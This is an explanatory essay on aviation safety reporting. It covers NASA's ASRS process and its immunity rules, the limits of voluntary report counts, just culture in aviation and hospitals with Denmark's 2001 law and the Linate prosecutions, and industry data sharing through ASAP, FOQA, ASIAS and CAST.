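Suppose an airline pilot descends below her assigned altitude because two charts disagree, notices the error and climbs back. She can report this to ASRS online or by post. If her airline runs its own reporting programme, it may be able to forward her report electronically. Her name and contact details go on a section of the form called the identification strip.

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens after a report arrives. Staff stamp it with the date and time, and two analysts read it within five working days. The analysts are retired controllers and mechanics, along with active and retired pilots. To avoid conflicts of interest, NASA does not let them hold continuing jobs with the FAA or an airline. They first check whether the report describes a crime or an accident. Such reports are not confidential, and the analysts must pass them on with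 the reporter's name attached. Otherwise, they put the report in a broad category, combine it with any others about the same event, and decide how much more work it deserves.

An analyst may telephone the pilot to clarify her account, but only before the staff return the strip to her, because they keep no copy. The strip is date-stamped, so she can prove that she filed on time. In Reynard's day, the return envelope also contained a letter of thanks, blank forms and the latest issue of *Callback*, ASRS's monthly newsletter. He thought people would stop reporting if they saw no sign that anyone used their reports.

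The analysts also remove names and other details that could identify the people involved. Until 1995, according to the FAA, they even removed the aircraft's make and model before entering a report in the database. That protected reporters, but it must have made it harder to spot a fault specific to one type of aircraft.

If the analysts choose her report for full analysis, they code it so that researchers can search for similar cases. They record what contributed to the error and what kept it from becoming an accident, such as a colleague's challenge or a controller's warning. After a final check, the staff add the account to a public database and destroy the original. ASRS keeps a broad classification of every report it receives, but many are not selected for further analysis and so never appear in the database.

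Analysts don't have to wait for any of this to warn people about an urgent hazard. Once they have removed the identifying details, they can send an Alert Bulletin to whoever can fix the problem, or a For Your Information notice if it is less pressing. They discuss some of these with the FAA in a monthly teleconference. In 2023 they sent a notice about the holding pattern (the loop that aircraft fly while they wait) at a navigation beacon. The FAA found that its charts for pilots and controllers showed different directions for the loop, and said it expected to correct them by 5 October. After another notice that year, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted "X" near a runway, although the existing marking met the standards.

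ASRS can't order anyone to make such changes, and Billings thought it should not campaign for them either. He thought the industry had to settle whether remedies were feasible and worth the cost, and that a reporting system must stay dispassionate to remain credible. Reynard was a little less strict. He described people asking ASRS for data when a safety improvement was close to acceptance and needed "a little extra push", and he counted this among the system's benefits.

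By April 2026 ASRS had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. The table shows how its intake has grown. The 1996 figure comes from NASA's *Bill Reynard A Lawyer for All Seasons* (1996), and the 2023–24 average is calculated from an annual total published by NASA.

| Period | Reports per month |
| --- | --- |
| First years | about 400 |
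| March 1996 | 2,568 |
| 2023, average | 8,841 |
| October 2023 to September 2024, average | 10,935 |
| February 2026 | 8,846 |

ASRS now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, according to NASA's anniversary account, so intake in February 2026 was lower than usual. ASRS issued 36 alerts that month, 13 of them about airport facilities or procedures. Airports were also the most common subject of alerts between 2014 and 2023, followed by aircraft systems. Alerts suit hazards that somebody can fix by repainting, repairing or redrawing something. Lapses of attention are harder to fix with an alert, and ASRS deals with that kind of problem mainly through its newsletter and research.

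### What the immunity covers

Reynard distinguished two kinds of protection. "Use immunity" prevents the FAA from using a report against the person who sent it. "Transactional immunity" spares that person the penalty even if the FAA learns of the violation another way. He thought use immunity was essential, but that a reporting system could conceivably start without transactional immunity.

Use immunity has been part of the federal aviation regulations since 1979. The FAA may not use ASRS reports, or information derived from them, in any enforcement action, except where they concern crimes or accidents. Transactional immunity is the limited immunity that pilots usually have in mind when they talk about filing a "NASA form". Its terms are in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), an advisory circular. The FAA will not impose a civil penalty or suspend a certificate (the document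 that licenses a pilot or mechanic) if the case meets four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a criminal offence or an accident, and did not lead to an action revealing that the person lacked qualification or competency.
- The FAA has not found, in an earlier enforcement action, that the person violated aviation law or regulations in the five years before the event.
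- The person can prove that they sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or within 10 days of when they became aware of it or should have.

A December 2011 revision of the circular added the last part of the deadline. Before that, the 10 days ran from the violation. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) pointed out that pilots often first learned of a possible violation when an inspector called several weeks after the flight, too late to file. Many FAA officials granted the waiver anyway, but pilots could not rely on it.

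The waiver removes the penalty but not the finding of a violation. In the example of the two charts, the controller might report the pilot's altitude deviation to the FAA. The FAA could investigate using the controller's evidence and conclude that she had broken a rule. She would then produce her stamped strip and keep flying, but the finding would stay on her record. It would also disqualify her from another waiver for any violation in the next five years. She could still send reports to NASA during that time, and the FAA could not use them against her.

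United's crew could probably have met these conditions in 1974, since they had made an honest mistake and damaged nothing. TWA's crew could not have, even if they had survived, because the waiver excludes accidents. A pilot who knowingly went below the minimum altitude to get under the cloud would also have no protection, though it isn't always so easy to tell recklessness from honest error. Anyone who reports a crime or an accident to ASRS loses confidentiality as well as immunity, and NASA asks people not to send such reports.

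The protection for people who file reports has other gaps. The FAA notes that its circular does not have the force of law, so the waiver of penalties rests on agency policy, whereas the ban on using reports is a regulation. The circular does not protect people from discipline by their employers, and it does not list revocation, the outright loss of a certificate, among the penalties the FAA will waive. Air traffic controllers come under a separate programme.

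The waiver was broader until July 1979, when the FAA narrowed it after an argument over whether it should exist at all. Reynard believed that keeping the broader version would eventually have ended both the waiver and the reporting system, because the FAA also had to enforce its rules. He was defending his own programme, but there is some support for his view. Monthly intake is now more than 20 times what it was in the early years, so the narrower terms have not stopped people from reporting. Confidentiality may matter more to them than the breadth of the waiver, and the FAA states that nobody has breached confidentiality since NASA took over.

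### Why more reports need not mean more danger

The number of reports depends on how often something happens and on how willing people are to report it. If N is the number of events in a year and p is the share that people report, ASRS receives R = N × p reports. Its staff know R but not N or p.

Suppose pilots stray from their assigned altitude 1,000 times a year and report one case in ten, so ASRS receives 100 reports. If a campaign to encourage reporting raises that to one case in five, ASRS will receive 200 reports, and the problem will seem to have doubled even though pilots are making just as many mistakes. If the number of mistakes also halves, ASRS will still receive 100 reports, and the large improvement won't be visible in the count.

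Organisations can interpret both rises and falls in report numbers as good signs. AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’* reports that NASA welcomed a surge in reports in 2023 as evidence that aviation workers were willing to speak up. The 2023 total of 106,087 was slightly below the 107,879 reports ASRS received in 2019, so it was not a record. Reports to the Air Charter Safety Foundation, which runs a reporting programme for charter and business operators, fell in 2025. In its *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview*, the foundation took the fall as an encouraging sign that safety measures were working, but also promised to watch for "Reporting Fatigue".

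We can't tell from the counts alone which organisation is right. The foundation's monthly reports had already fallen from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. It suggested several explanations, including the season, better compliance and lower participation. AIN (2025), an aviation news outlet, thought lower participation could be the more likely explanation, because ASRS and other programmes were still receiving plenty of reports.

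The number of reports also depends on the amount of flying. ASRS's intake fell by 39% in 2020, to 65,656 reports, because the pandemic had grounded so many aircraft, so the drop doesn't show that each flight became safer. Adjusting for traffic corrects for this, but the share of events that people report remains unknown.

That share also varies from one group to another. In the year to September 2024, airline pilots filed 52.1% of reports, flight attendants 15.7%, and private and other general aviation pilots 14.4%. Controllers filed only 3.2%, but they have their own programme, so this doesn't show that they make few mistakes. A researcher relying on ASRS will therefore see far more accounts of misunderstandings from pilots than from controllers.

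Immunity skews the sample further. Pilots often file to qualify for the waiver, according to AOPA. They have the most reason to file after breaking a rule in a way a controller may have seen, such as missing an assigned altitude. They have no such incentive to report a confusing chart that hasn't yet led anyone to break a rule. If the two hazards were equally common, ASRS would probably receive more reports of the altitude errors.

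ASRS's paper *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* accepts that voluntary reports are not a representative sample, and objects that people sometimes treat them as one. The system's defenders point out that the counts still give a minimum. Between 1988 and 1994, pilots and others reported 34,404 cases of aircraft overshooting an altitude, so if the accounts were accurate, at least that many took place. A minimum can be enough to justify action, but it can't show whether a problem is getting worse, or whether it is more common than problems people are less inclined to report.

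To estimate how often something happens, researchers have to choose whom to survey instead of relying on voluntary reports. NASA tried this in a separate survey of pilots. According to the National Academies, it drew names from the FAA's register of certificate holders and aimed for 8,000 completed surveys from airline pilots alone. This method avoids the bias of relying on volunteers, although some people will still refuse or misremember. It also costs far more than collecting voluntary reports, and the survey never became a permanent program alongside ASRS.

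### The limits of one person's account

NASA warns on its *ASRS Database Online* page that it "does not verify or validate reports". Reynard explained that analysts may telephone the reporter but may not contact anyone else to check the story. ASRS also has no budget for investigations. Calling the airline or the control tower could reveal who filed the report, so independent checking would be hard to combine with the promise of confidentiality.

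A pilot who wants a waiver gains nothing with the FAA by describing a deliberate violation as an accident, because the FAA doesn't see her report. She needs only the stamped strip to show that she filed on time. She may still flatter herself or misremember. Reynard conceded that reporters have biases and fears, but he found most of them frank. In the mid-1990s, when ASRS had received about 297,000 reports, he said that people admitted to human error in more than 70% of them.

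He also argued that asking the person involved is usually better than questioning bystanders or guessing. This argument is most convincing when the hazard is a misunderstanding. The United captain was wrong about what his clearance allowed, but his report was still useful because other pilots needed to know about his mistaken belief. The argument is weaker when a pilot blames a faulty part or another person, because even a sincere pilot may be wrong about the cause. Someone then has to check the account against maintenance records or recordings.

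ASRS leaves that check to whoever receives the alert. In 2023 it sent a notice about taxiing procedures on Charlotte airport's ramp, where aircraft park and manoeuvre. An FAA regional office replied that the airport had reviewed the case, concluded that a ramp controller had given a crew the wrong instructions, and was working with the controllers to prevent a repeat. The airport had records and authority that ASRS lacked, but it was also judging a complaint about its own operation.

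## Just culture and the limits of punishment

The FAA can't use an ASRS report against the pilot who sent it. But her airline can discipline her if it learns of the mistake another way, and a prosecutor may charge her if people die. Aviation usually addresses both risks with "just culture", a policy of punishing gross negligence and deliberate harm but not honest error.

### Why neither simple rule works

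Guidance from EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic management in Europe, gives the example of a mechanic who installs a part wrongly because the maintenance manual is confusing (*Establishment of 'Just Culture' Principles in ATM Safety Data Reporting and Assessment*, 2006). If the mechanic admits the mistake and his managers punish him, the manual stays in use and his colleagues learn to keep quiet. The problem may not come up again until an accident hearing, where witnesses testify that everyone knew about it.

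The threat of punishment probably discourages more reports than errors, because people don't choose to misread a manual but can choose whether to tell anyone. This seems to have harmed hospitals badly. According to *Patient Safety and the "Just Culture"* (Marx, 2001), Harvard professor Lucian Leape told the US Congress that hospital reporting systems captured only 2 to 3% of major errors. Staff often reported only what they could not conceal. Leape blamed punishment, though people also stay silent because reports take time to write or they doubt that managers will act.

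A promise never to punish anyone fails for a different reason. In *Engineering a Safety Culture* (1997), James Reason, a British psychologist who studied human error, called a "no-blame" culture neither feasible nor desirable. He noted that a small share of unsafe acts involve sabotage, substance abuse or reckless rule-breaking. He thought workers would not believe in a blanket amnesty for these and would see it as unjust. Managers would also have to break the promise if a pilot turned up drunk, which would give honest pilots less reason to trust it.

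### From Reason's idea to European law

Reason wanted "an atmosphere of trust" in which people report safety problems but also know which behaviour is unacceptable. One of his models was British Airways, which told its crews that it would consider discipline only if someone had taken an action or risk that "no reasonably prudent employee" with the same training and experience would have taken. Its pilots filed more than three times as many safety reports in 1995 as in 1990, while the number of reports in the two highest risk categories fell by two-thirds between early 1993 and early 1995. A rise in reports is hard to interpret on its own, but a fall in the serious ones at the same time is more encouraging, even though British Airways ran the system that assigned the risk categories.

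David Marx, a lawyer, brought the idea to hospitals in his 2001 primer. The American Nurses Association's *Just Culture* credits him with the first use of the term, but Reason had used it four years earlier. Marx sorted conduct into human error, negligence, recklessness and intentional rule violation, and showed that one event can involve several of them. In one of his examples, a hospital worker draws blood from a patient who is annoyed by the bright lights. To let the patient rest, she labels the tubes at the nurses' station, although she knows the rules require her to label them at the bedside. She puts the patient's name on somebody else's blood, and the patient later has a moderately severe reaction to a transfusion.

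Marx classed this as an error, as negligence and as a knowing violation, but not as recklessness, because the worker had not seen a significant risk in moving the tubes. He asked whether she would have told the truth if she had expected discipline for breaking the rule. In another example, a technologist who disliked her supervisor skipped a required second check and forged a colleague's initials. The patient got the right blood and came to no harm, but Marx considered the technologist's conduct worse than the first worker's.

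He later settled on three categories, which are now the usual vocabulary:

- Human error is doing something other than what one should have done, without meaning to.
- At-risk behaviour is choosing to do something risky without recognising the risk, or while wrongly believing that it is justified.
- Recklessness is consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk.

Marx advises consoling people after an error, coaching them after at-risk behaviour and punishing them for recklessness. The hospital worker's shortcut would now count as at-risk behaviour.

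The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) made just culture a legal term. It defines just culture as one in which front-line operators and others are not punished for actions, omissions or decisions "commensurate with their experience and training", but in which gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts are not tolerated. SKYbrary's *European Union Regulations*, a page on an aviation safety reference site, highlights the clause that removes this protection for wilful misconduct, and for a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" combined with a profound failure of professional responsibility. The regulation directs governments not to bring proceedings over inadvertent breaches that they discover only through incident reports, but it leaves national criminal law in place.

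There is little evidence on how much the law has changed what pilots do. Bjørn and Grønlykke (2025), two students at Lund University, interviewed 13 European airline captains and found them generally positive about just culture. They concluded that just culture had not yet increased reporting as much as it could, but 13 interviews are too few to show how widespread this shortfall is.

### One skipped checklist, several verdicts

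The substitution test is whether a colleague with comparable training could have done the same thing in the same circumstances. If so, the cause probably lies in the circumstances, and punishing one person won't change them. In a flowchart by Reason that EUROCONTROL reproduces, the test comes after questions about intended harm, drugs or alcohol, and knowing violations. EUROCONTROL advises using the chart late in an investigation, once the causes are clear.

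In an invented case, a first officer reading a checklist aloud before take-off skips the item confirming that the crew has extended the flaps, the wing panels that provide extra lift at low speed. A warning horn sounds as the captain adds power. He stops the aircraft, and she reports the event.

First, suppose a controller called with a new runway when the pilot was halfway through the list, and she resumed one line too low. She didn't mean to skip anything, and other pilots could easily have lost their place too. This is human error, which is "blameless" on the chart. The airline should change the procedure so that crews start the list again after any interruption, which Marx says many pilots already do. If she has made several such errors this year, this one is still blameless on the chart, but training or counselling is recommended.

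If she had missed the item on a quiet morning without the interruption, she would fail the substitution test, because nearly all her colleagues would have read it. The next step in the chart is to consider her training and experience. Her lapse is a "system induced error" if the airline had rushed her onto an unfamiliar aircraft, and a "possible negligent error" if it had trained her properly.

In a third version she skips the list on purpose and sets the aircraft up from memory because the schedule is tight. Most first officers at her airline do the same, and nothing has ever gone wrong. Marx would call this at-risk behaviour. The airline should coach her, and it should also fix the schedule, or the others will carry on as before. Reason's chart treats this very common kind of violation more harshly, because it deals with knowing violations before it reaches the substitution test. Unless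 the checklist was unworkable, for example because crews had no time to read it, she has committed a "possible reckless violation" no matter how many of her colleagues do the same. EUROCONTROL also prints a second chart, for air traffic controllers, which includes the question of whether most of them would have done the same and a category for routine rule-breaking.

Finally, suppose she sees a light showing that the flaps have failed to extend but skips the item so that the captain won't cancel the flight. She knows the danger and ignores it, which hardly any colleague would do. Both approaches treat this as reckless, and the airline should punish her.

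The outcome should not affect any of these verdicts. PSNet's *Making Just Culture a Reality*, published on an American patient safety website, recommends judging people's choices rather than the severity of the result. If the horn had failed in the first version and the aircraft had crashed, the first officer's mistake would have been the same, but her legal position would have been different because the ASRS waiver excludes accidents. The Danish law that many people regard as the strongest example of just culture also excludes them.

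### What Denmark changed in 2001

In 1997 Denmark's freedom of information act forced its aviation regulator to reveal the contents of safety reports. Airlines and other operators protested, and by 1998 the number of reports was half what it had been in 1996, according to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by one of the regulator's directors.

Danish air traffic controllers also feared prosecution, because the authorities had prosecuted some of them over losses of separation, in which aircraft come closer together than the rules allow. Sweden had about as much civilian traffic but recorded far more safety events. In 2000 the head of the Danish controllers' association said on national television that her members kept quiet about losses of separation because they feared punishment and exposure. A parliamentary committee took up the issue, and parliament voted unanimously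 for a new law in May 2001.

The system opened that August. Denmark summarised it for other countries in ICAO's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). Pilots, controllers, mechanics and airports must report safety events or face a fine. Officials commit an offence if they disclose the reports, which are exempt from the freedom of information act. Anyone who reports within 72 hours is immune from prosecution and discipline, unless the event was an accident or involved sabotage, substance abuse or gross negligence.

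The rules also make silence risky. If a pilot reports a controller's mistake, the controller keeps the immunity only by reporting it too. And unlike ASRS, the Danish system allows investigators to check a story. At Naviair, the company that runs Danish air traffic control, they know who filed each report, interview the controllers involved and compare their accounts with radar and voice recordings. They can give management a reporter's name only in cases of gross negligence, substance abuse or doubtful competence, according to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024). Naviair may then retrain the controller or take them off duty, but not as a punishment. (A controller who loses a licence this way may not appreciate the distinction.)

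Naviair received 20 reports in the first 24 hours. The table uses its figures, as published by EUROCONTROL, and the regulator's.

| Type of report | Before the law | After the law | Is the comparison fair? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All reports from controllers | 15 in a year | 980 in the first year | No, because the law required them to report many more kinds of event |
| Losses of separation | about 15 a year | 40–50 a year, two years on | Yes, because reporting these was already compulsory |
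| Operational reports, such as those from pilots | not given | more than 75% higher | Partly, because the earlier reports were not compulsory |

The jump from 15 to 980 is the least useful comparison, as Naviair itself warned, though it is the most striking. Reported losses of separation, a more useful measure, roughly tripled. The actual number is unlikely to have tripled, so most of the increase probably came from events that Danish controllers would previously have hidden. If the actual number stayed the same, controllers had been reporting at most about a third of their losses of separation.

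These figures can't show which part of the law worked, because Denmark introduced the duty to report, the immunity and the secrecy together, and Naviair also briefed every controller. In the slump after 1997, reports halved when the regulator lost its ability to keep them private, so confidentiality seems to matter a great deal even when the penalties stay the same.

More reports also don't prove that flying became safer. The best Danish evidence on safety itself is about runway incursions by private aircraft. The regulator ran a campaign against them in autumn 2002 after seeing a pattern in the reports, and later traced the problem mainly to one airport with a complicated layout. Recorded cases rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell every year to 9 in 2006. Total reporting held steady at around 3,700 a year, so the fall probably wasn't just due to people losing interest in reporting.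 Changes in traffic, or less reporting by private pilots in particular, may still have contributed.

When the regulator published its first statistics, the Danish media mostly took them as a sign that flying was unsafe. Naviair said the real test of the system would be a fatal disaster, which Denmark had not yet faced.

### Dekker's objection

Sidney Dekker, who researches human error and accidents, argued in *Just culture* (2008) that people create culpability by choosing how to describe an act, and that it is not a fixed property of the act itself. A safety investigator may say that the first officer lost her place after an interruption, while a prosecutor looking at the same recording says that she neglected a duty on which lives depended. Dekker therefore thinks it is wrong to assume, as the discussion so far has, that a good enough test will find the line between honest mistakes and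 unacceptable behaviour. For him, the critical question is who gets to draw that line. Dekker acknowledged that EUROCONTROL, whose guidance relies on such a line, partly funded the research.

In the third version of the checklist case, somebody has to decide whether the list was workable, and at an airline that may be the manager who set the schedule. Somebody also has to decide which colleagues count as comparable. First officers at the same airline would say that they all skip the list, while an expert witness from a stricter airline would be appalled. EUROCONTROL's guidance is inconsistent. It states that there is "no strict dividing line" between deliberate and unintentional acts, but also that cases of gross negligence should be obvious. One of its examples of good practice is an Alaska Airlines policy that allows discipline for a "series of errors" showing a general lack of care. The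 policy defines a series as more than one error, and managers decide when the policy applies.

Defenders of formal tests reply that individual choices do contribute to accidents, as Marx argues in PSNet's *Conversation with David Marx, JD*. In a separate interview with Dekker, PSNet raised the practical difficulty that organisations must somehow draw lines around unacceptable behaviour. After an incident, an airline must decide whether the first officer flies the next day. Without a written test, the decision depends on who is in charge that day and how angry they are. A test requires them to give reasons, which a union can compare with earlier cases. EUROCONTROL recommends letting a commission with equal numbers of managers and staff classify each error, although management keeps the final decision.

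The tests are still useful, but Dekker is right that they can't remove the need for judgement, so the people who apply them should be chosen carefully. His book *Just Culture* contrasts a retributive approach, based on who broke which rule and what they deserve, with his preferred restorative approach, based on who was hurt and what they need. The restorative approach may help people to speak honestly and repair the harm, but an airline would still have to decide what to do about a pilot who hid a flap failure.

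The commission also has no say in the most serious cases. EUROCONTROL's guidance sends suspected gross negligence straight to the judicial authorities, so a prosecutor or judge decides what counts as gross negligence. In *Retributive and Restorative Just Cultures*, a chapter of Dekker's book, an imaginary prosecutor promises nervous workers that he knows negligence when he sees it, and Dekker asks whether anyone does.

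### Prosecution after the Linate collision

On 8 October 2001, in thick fog at Milan's Linate airport, a Cessna business jet taxied onto a runway as an SAS airliner was taking off. They collided, and the airliner crashed into a baggage hangar. All 114 people on the two aircraft died, along with four airport workers. The Cessna's crew had taken the wrong taxiway, but the airport had no working ground radar, and its signs and markings were poor.

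In 2004 an Italian court convicted four officials of manslaughter and sentenced the duty controller and the airport's manager to eight years each. FlightGlobal argued that punishing individuals so heavily for the failures of a system could teach others to "keep your head down", though it hoped the publicity might remind managers of their obligations. The international controllers' federation also condemned the sentences and complained that Europe was not enforcing its airport standards, according to FlightGlobal's *Anger at jail terms for controllers and managers found guilty of negligence*.

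An appeal court acquitted the airport manager in July 2006, as Avionews' *Trial for Linate air disaster* reported, and convicted five people, some of whom had not been among the first four. Italy's highest court upheld those convictions in February 2008, with sentences of three to six and a half years, according to the Associated Press' *Convictions Stand in Milan Airport Crash* (2008). One court had sentenced the airport manager to eight years and another had acquitted him over the same collision, which closely fits Dekker's argument.

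The prosecution may discourage reporting indirectly. It broke no promise to people who file reports, since even Denmark's law offers no immunity after an accident. But a controller who reads about Linate may write down as little as possible about the next close call, and managers may worry that a file of old warnings will one day be used to prove that the risk was obvious. FlightGlobal predicted such a reaction but had not measured one.

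Investigators also can't guarantee witnesses that a court will never see their statements. Annex 13, as EUROCONTROL quoted it in 2006, reserves witness statements and cockpit recordings for safety investigations unless a country's judicial authority decides that the benefits of disclosing them outweigh the harm to this and future investigations. American limits on using NTSB reports in civil suits don't solve this problem, because they cover claims for damages, not criminal prosecutions.

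The victims' families have a strong case for prosecution. They had no part in the bargain that trades immunity for information, and an Annex 13 investigation may not tell them who was to blame. A trial can make officials answer for their decisions in public, and it can order compensation. The Linate families' committee, Comitato 8 Ottobre, records in *Note informative sull'andamento del processo ordinario e di quello abbreviato* that the first court also ordered the defendants and their organisations to pay damages. The Irish Times' *Four officials jailed over Italy's worst air disaster* reports that relatives and friends burst into tears when that court announced its verdict.

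Sandro Gualano, the former chief executive of Italy's air traffic agency, received the longest of the final sentences. He had far more power over equipment and procedures than anyone in the tower. Just culture developed mainly to protect people such as pilots and controllers, who work with equipment and procedures that others chose. It would protect the wrong people if executives could use it to avoid answering for hazards they had the power to fix.

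This argument is less persuasive when the defendants are front-line staff. In February 2004 a small jet carrying a medical team hit a mountain near Cagliari, in Sardinia, after its crew got permission to approach visually at night. Italian courts convicted two military controllers. *The 2004 Cagliari accident and afterwards*, in EUROCONTROL's safety magazine *HindSight*, calls the case a classic example of how hard it can be for just culture to survive alongside the courts. The Italian controllers' association insisted that the two had applied the rules on visual flight, according to Avionews' *Italian ANACNA*. The association was defending its own profession, but if it was right, the two controllers could have passed the substitution test and still been convicted.

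## How airlines and regulators pool data to find hazards before a crash

Between July 1994 and January 1997, U.S. airlines had 13 major fatal accidents, which killed 841 people, according to AeroSafety World (2007). After the Colgan crash in 2009, they went almost 16 years without another major fatal accident, which left investigators with few crashes to learn from. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) lists 65 U.S. airline accidents over 23 years that killed someone or destroyed an aircraft. That is fewer than three a year, spread over 14 categories.

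There were no accidents worldwide in 2025 from loss of control in flight, a leading cause of aviation deaths, according to TTR Weekly's *IATA releases 2025 Safety Report* (2026). That left no new crash to examine for evidence of whether stall training was working. But airlines made 38.7 million flights that year, and some must have included the kinds of mistakes that come before a crash. Airlines look for those mistakes in employee reports and the data their aircraft record on every flight.

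### Reports that the airline, the union and the FAA read together

The Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) began at American Airlines in 1994. Employees report safety problems to their airline, whereas reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) go to NASA. Airlines run their own ASAP programmes, often separate ones for pilots, mechanics and other groups, and by March 2025 there were 767 programmes at 262 operators. A committee, normally with members from the airline, the union and the FAA, decides whether to accept each report. Acceptance protects the employee's certificate, though the committee may ask for more training. The committee rejects reports that involve crimes, substance abuse, falsification or intentional rule-breaking.

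Unlike ASRS's analysts, the committee can check a report with other people, because it knows who filed it and which flight it concerns. Its airline and FAA members also work for organisations that can change a procedure or a rule. But employees have to trust both their employer and the FAA, which pilots were unwilling to do in 1975. The union's seat on the committee makes that easier.

The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) describes a 2017 case in which an airline crew landed on a taxiway at an airport without a control tower. The crew reported it through ASAP and talked freely to the FAA's investigators. They had seen only taxiway lights, because water had flooded an electrical box and put out the runway lights. If they had kept quiet, another crew could have made the same mistake the next night. The FAA chose this example to promote its approach, but the case shows why an agency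 might prefer an explanation to a penalty.

### One unstable approach, seen two ways

Flight data monitoring can detect hazards even when no one reports them. The airline downloads the recorded data after each flight, and software checks it for anything outside normal limits, such as a steep descent close to the ground. The American version is called Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA). Airlines usually restrict access to the crew's names, often to a "gatekeeper" from the pilots' union who can call the crew to ask what happened.

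In an invented case, an airliner is 1,000 feet above the runway and flying at 168 knots, but its target speed is 140. It is descending at 1,400 feet a minute with its engines idling. Airlines commonly require an approach to be stable by about this height, which means the aircraft is near its landing speed, is descending at no more than about 1,000 feet a minute, and has its wheels and flaps set for landing. If the approach isn't stable, the crew should climb away and try again. This crew continues and lands safely, and the captain files an ASAP report.

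| What the airline wants to know | Flight data | Captain's report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How fast was the aircraft at 1,000 feet? | 168 knots | "A bit fast" |
| When did the approach become stable? | At 400 feet | At about 700 feet |
| Where did it touch down? | 600 metres beyond the usual point | Not mentioned |
| Why was it high and fast? | No information | A controller kept it high, then asked the crew to keep their speed up |
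| Why did nobody abandon the approach? | No information | The first officer was about to speak up when the controller called |

If the airline had only the data, it might assume that the crew had ignored the rule and send them for retraining. With only the report, it would think the approach had become stable 300 feet higher than it did. The captain made an honest mistake about the height, as people often do when they are busy.

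The data also show how often something happens, which voluntary reports can't. If every aircraft in the fleet records its flights, the airline can count all the unstable approaches, including those nobody reported. But it can count only the events it has set the software to detect. A confusing chart that hasn't yet misled anyone won't appear in the data, though a pilot might report it.

Mwendwa (2021), in *Achieving Global Safety Data Aggregation and Processing*, points out that pilot reports and onboard data, even together, lack the context of nearby traffic, congestion, weather and what controllers said. In this case, radar might show whether the controller was handling a faster jet behind the airliner. If so, retraining the airline's pilots would not fix the problem.

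### Why one airline's data may not be enough

Suppose about 3% of an airline's approaches are unstable, and it makes 40 approaches a month to the runway in the example. It would expect one or two unstable approaches there, but this month it finds four. Chance alone would produce four or more in about 3% of months, so an airline that watches 100 such runways would get about three of these false alarms every month.

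If ten airlines with similar traffic combine their data, they have 400 approaches and would expect 12 to be unstable. If they find 40, chance is no longer a believable explanation. The airlines train their pilots separately, so the cause is probably something they share, such as an arrival route that keeps aircraft too high. The FAA can change that route, but no airline can do so alone.

The FAA and the industry set up Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) in the late 2000s to find hazards before they cause a crash. It combines flight data and employee reports with government records. By 2018 its members included 46 scheduled airlines and five manufacturers, and it had data from operators responsible for 99% of American commercial airline operations.

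One of its discoveries concerned terrain alarms, which warn pilots that they are flying too close to the ground. These alarms have almost eliminated crashes in which a crew flies a working aircraft into a hillside. But reports showed that they sometimes went off when there was no danger, and that pilots were starting to discount them. ASIAS analysts identified the conditions that triggered the false alarms, and the industry adopted two measures to reduce them. The FAA says that reports of false alarms then fell, but it gives no numbers, and pilots may also have tired of reporting them.

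Mwendwa of MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that helps the FAA analyse such data, argues that wider sharing could have exposed problems with the Boeing 737 MAX before its two crashes. The aircraft was new, and each airline and country had data from only a few flights. The argument is plausible, but Mwendwa offers no analysis to support it. If the fault had appeared on hardly any flights before the first crash, even a worldwide database may have contained little evidence of it.

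Unusual data are often harmless. In *A Future In-time Aviation Safety Management System (IASMS) Perspective*, Ellis, Prinzel and colleagues explain that software can pick out flights that differ statistically from the rest, but an expert has to decide which matter for safety. They describe a machine-learning method that sends experts only the most informative cases. It needed 70% fewer expert judgements than a manual review and was about as accurate.

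### Who may see the data

An airline might reasonably fear that a competitor would advertise its own lower rate of unstable approaches, or that a lawyer would use the figures in court. Pilots worry that the data will be used to discipline them. The rules therefore restrict who can see the data and how they can use it.

Federal regulations bar the FAA from using data from an approved FOQA programme in enforcement against the airline or its employees, except over criminal or deliberate acts. A separate order protects information that companies share through the U.S. Aviation Safety Team, which grew out of the ASIAS executive board and includes the FAA, airlines, manufacturers and unions. The FAA's *Notice of Proposed Order Designating U.S. Aviation Safety Team (USAST)* (2025) set out the proposed terms, and AVweb's *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* describes the final version. The public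 generally can't obtain the shared information through freedom of information requests, and the protection can last indefinitely. The FAA may publish summaries that don't identify anyone.

The proposed order justified secrecy partly by the concern that people would use the information for purposes other than safety. It allowed the FAA to share data with outside parties only if they gave adequate written assurances, but it did not explicitly ban commercial use. It also did not protect information about several kinds of misconduct, including information that would "generally demonstrate a lack of care, judgment, or responsibility". That could describe many honest mistakes, so Dekker's question of who draws the line applies to shared data too.

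Removing identifying details limits what analysts can learn. ICAO's *Global Safety Information Management Exchange* (2024), an FAA-led guide, states that identified data allow the richest analysis. One option it describes is to delete the flight number, the aircraft's registration and the date early on. But without the date, analysts can't match an unstable approach to that day's wind. The other option is to keep the details for analysis and remove them before publication, which produces better findings but requires more trust from airlines.

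### How CAST decides what to fix first

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), a voluntary partnership of government agencies, airlines, manufacturers and unions, does much of the work of deciding which of the hazards analysts have found should get money first. CAST dates from 1997, when a White House commission responded to a run of crashes by calling for an 80% cut in the fatal accident rate within ten years. Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who took part in CAST, described its method in AeroSafety World.

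CAST first compiled a baseline list of American airline crashes between 1987 and 1996 that had killed someone or destroyed an aircraft. It then set up a team for each major type of crash. The first team studied ten well-documented crashes in which crews had flown working aircraft into the ground. It wrote out the sequence of events in each, identified what had gone wrong at each step, and proposed 106 remedies, scoring each for how effective it would be.

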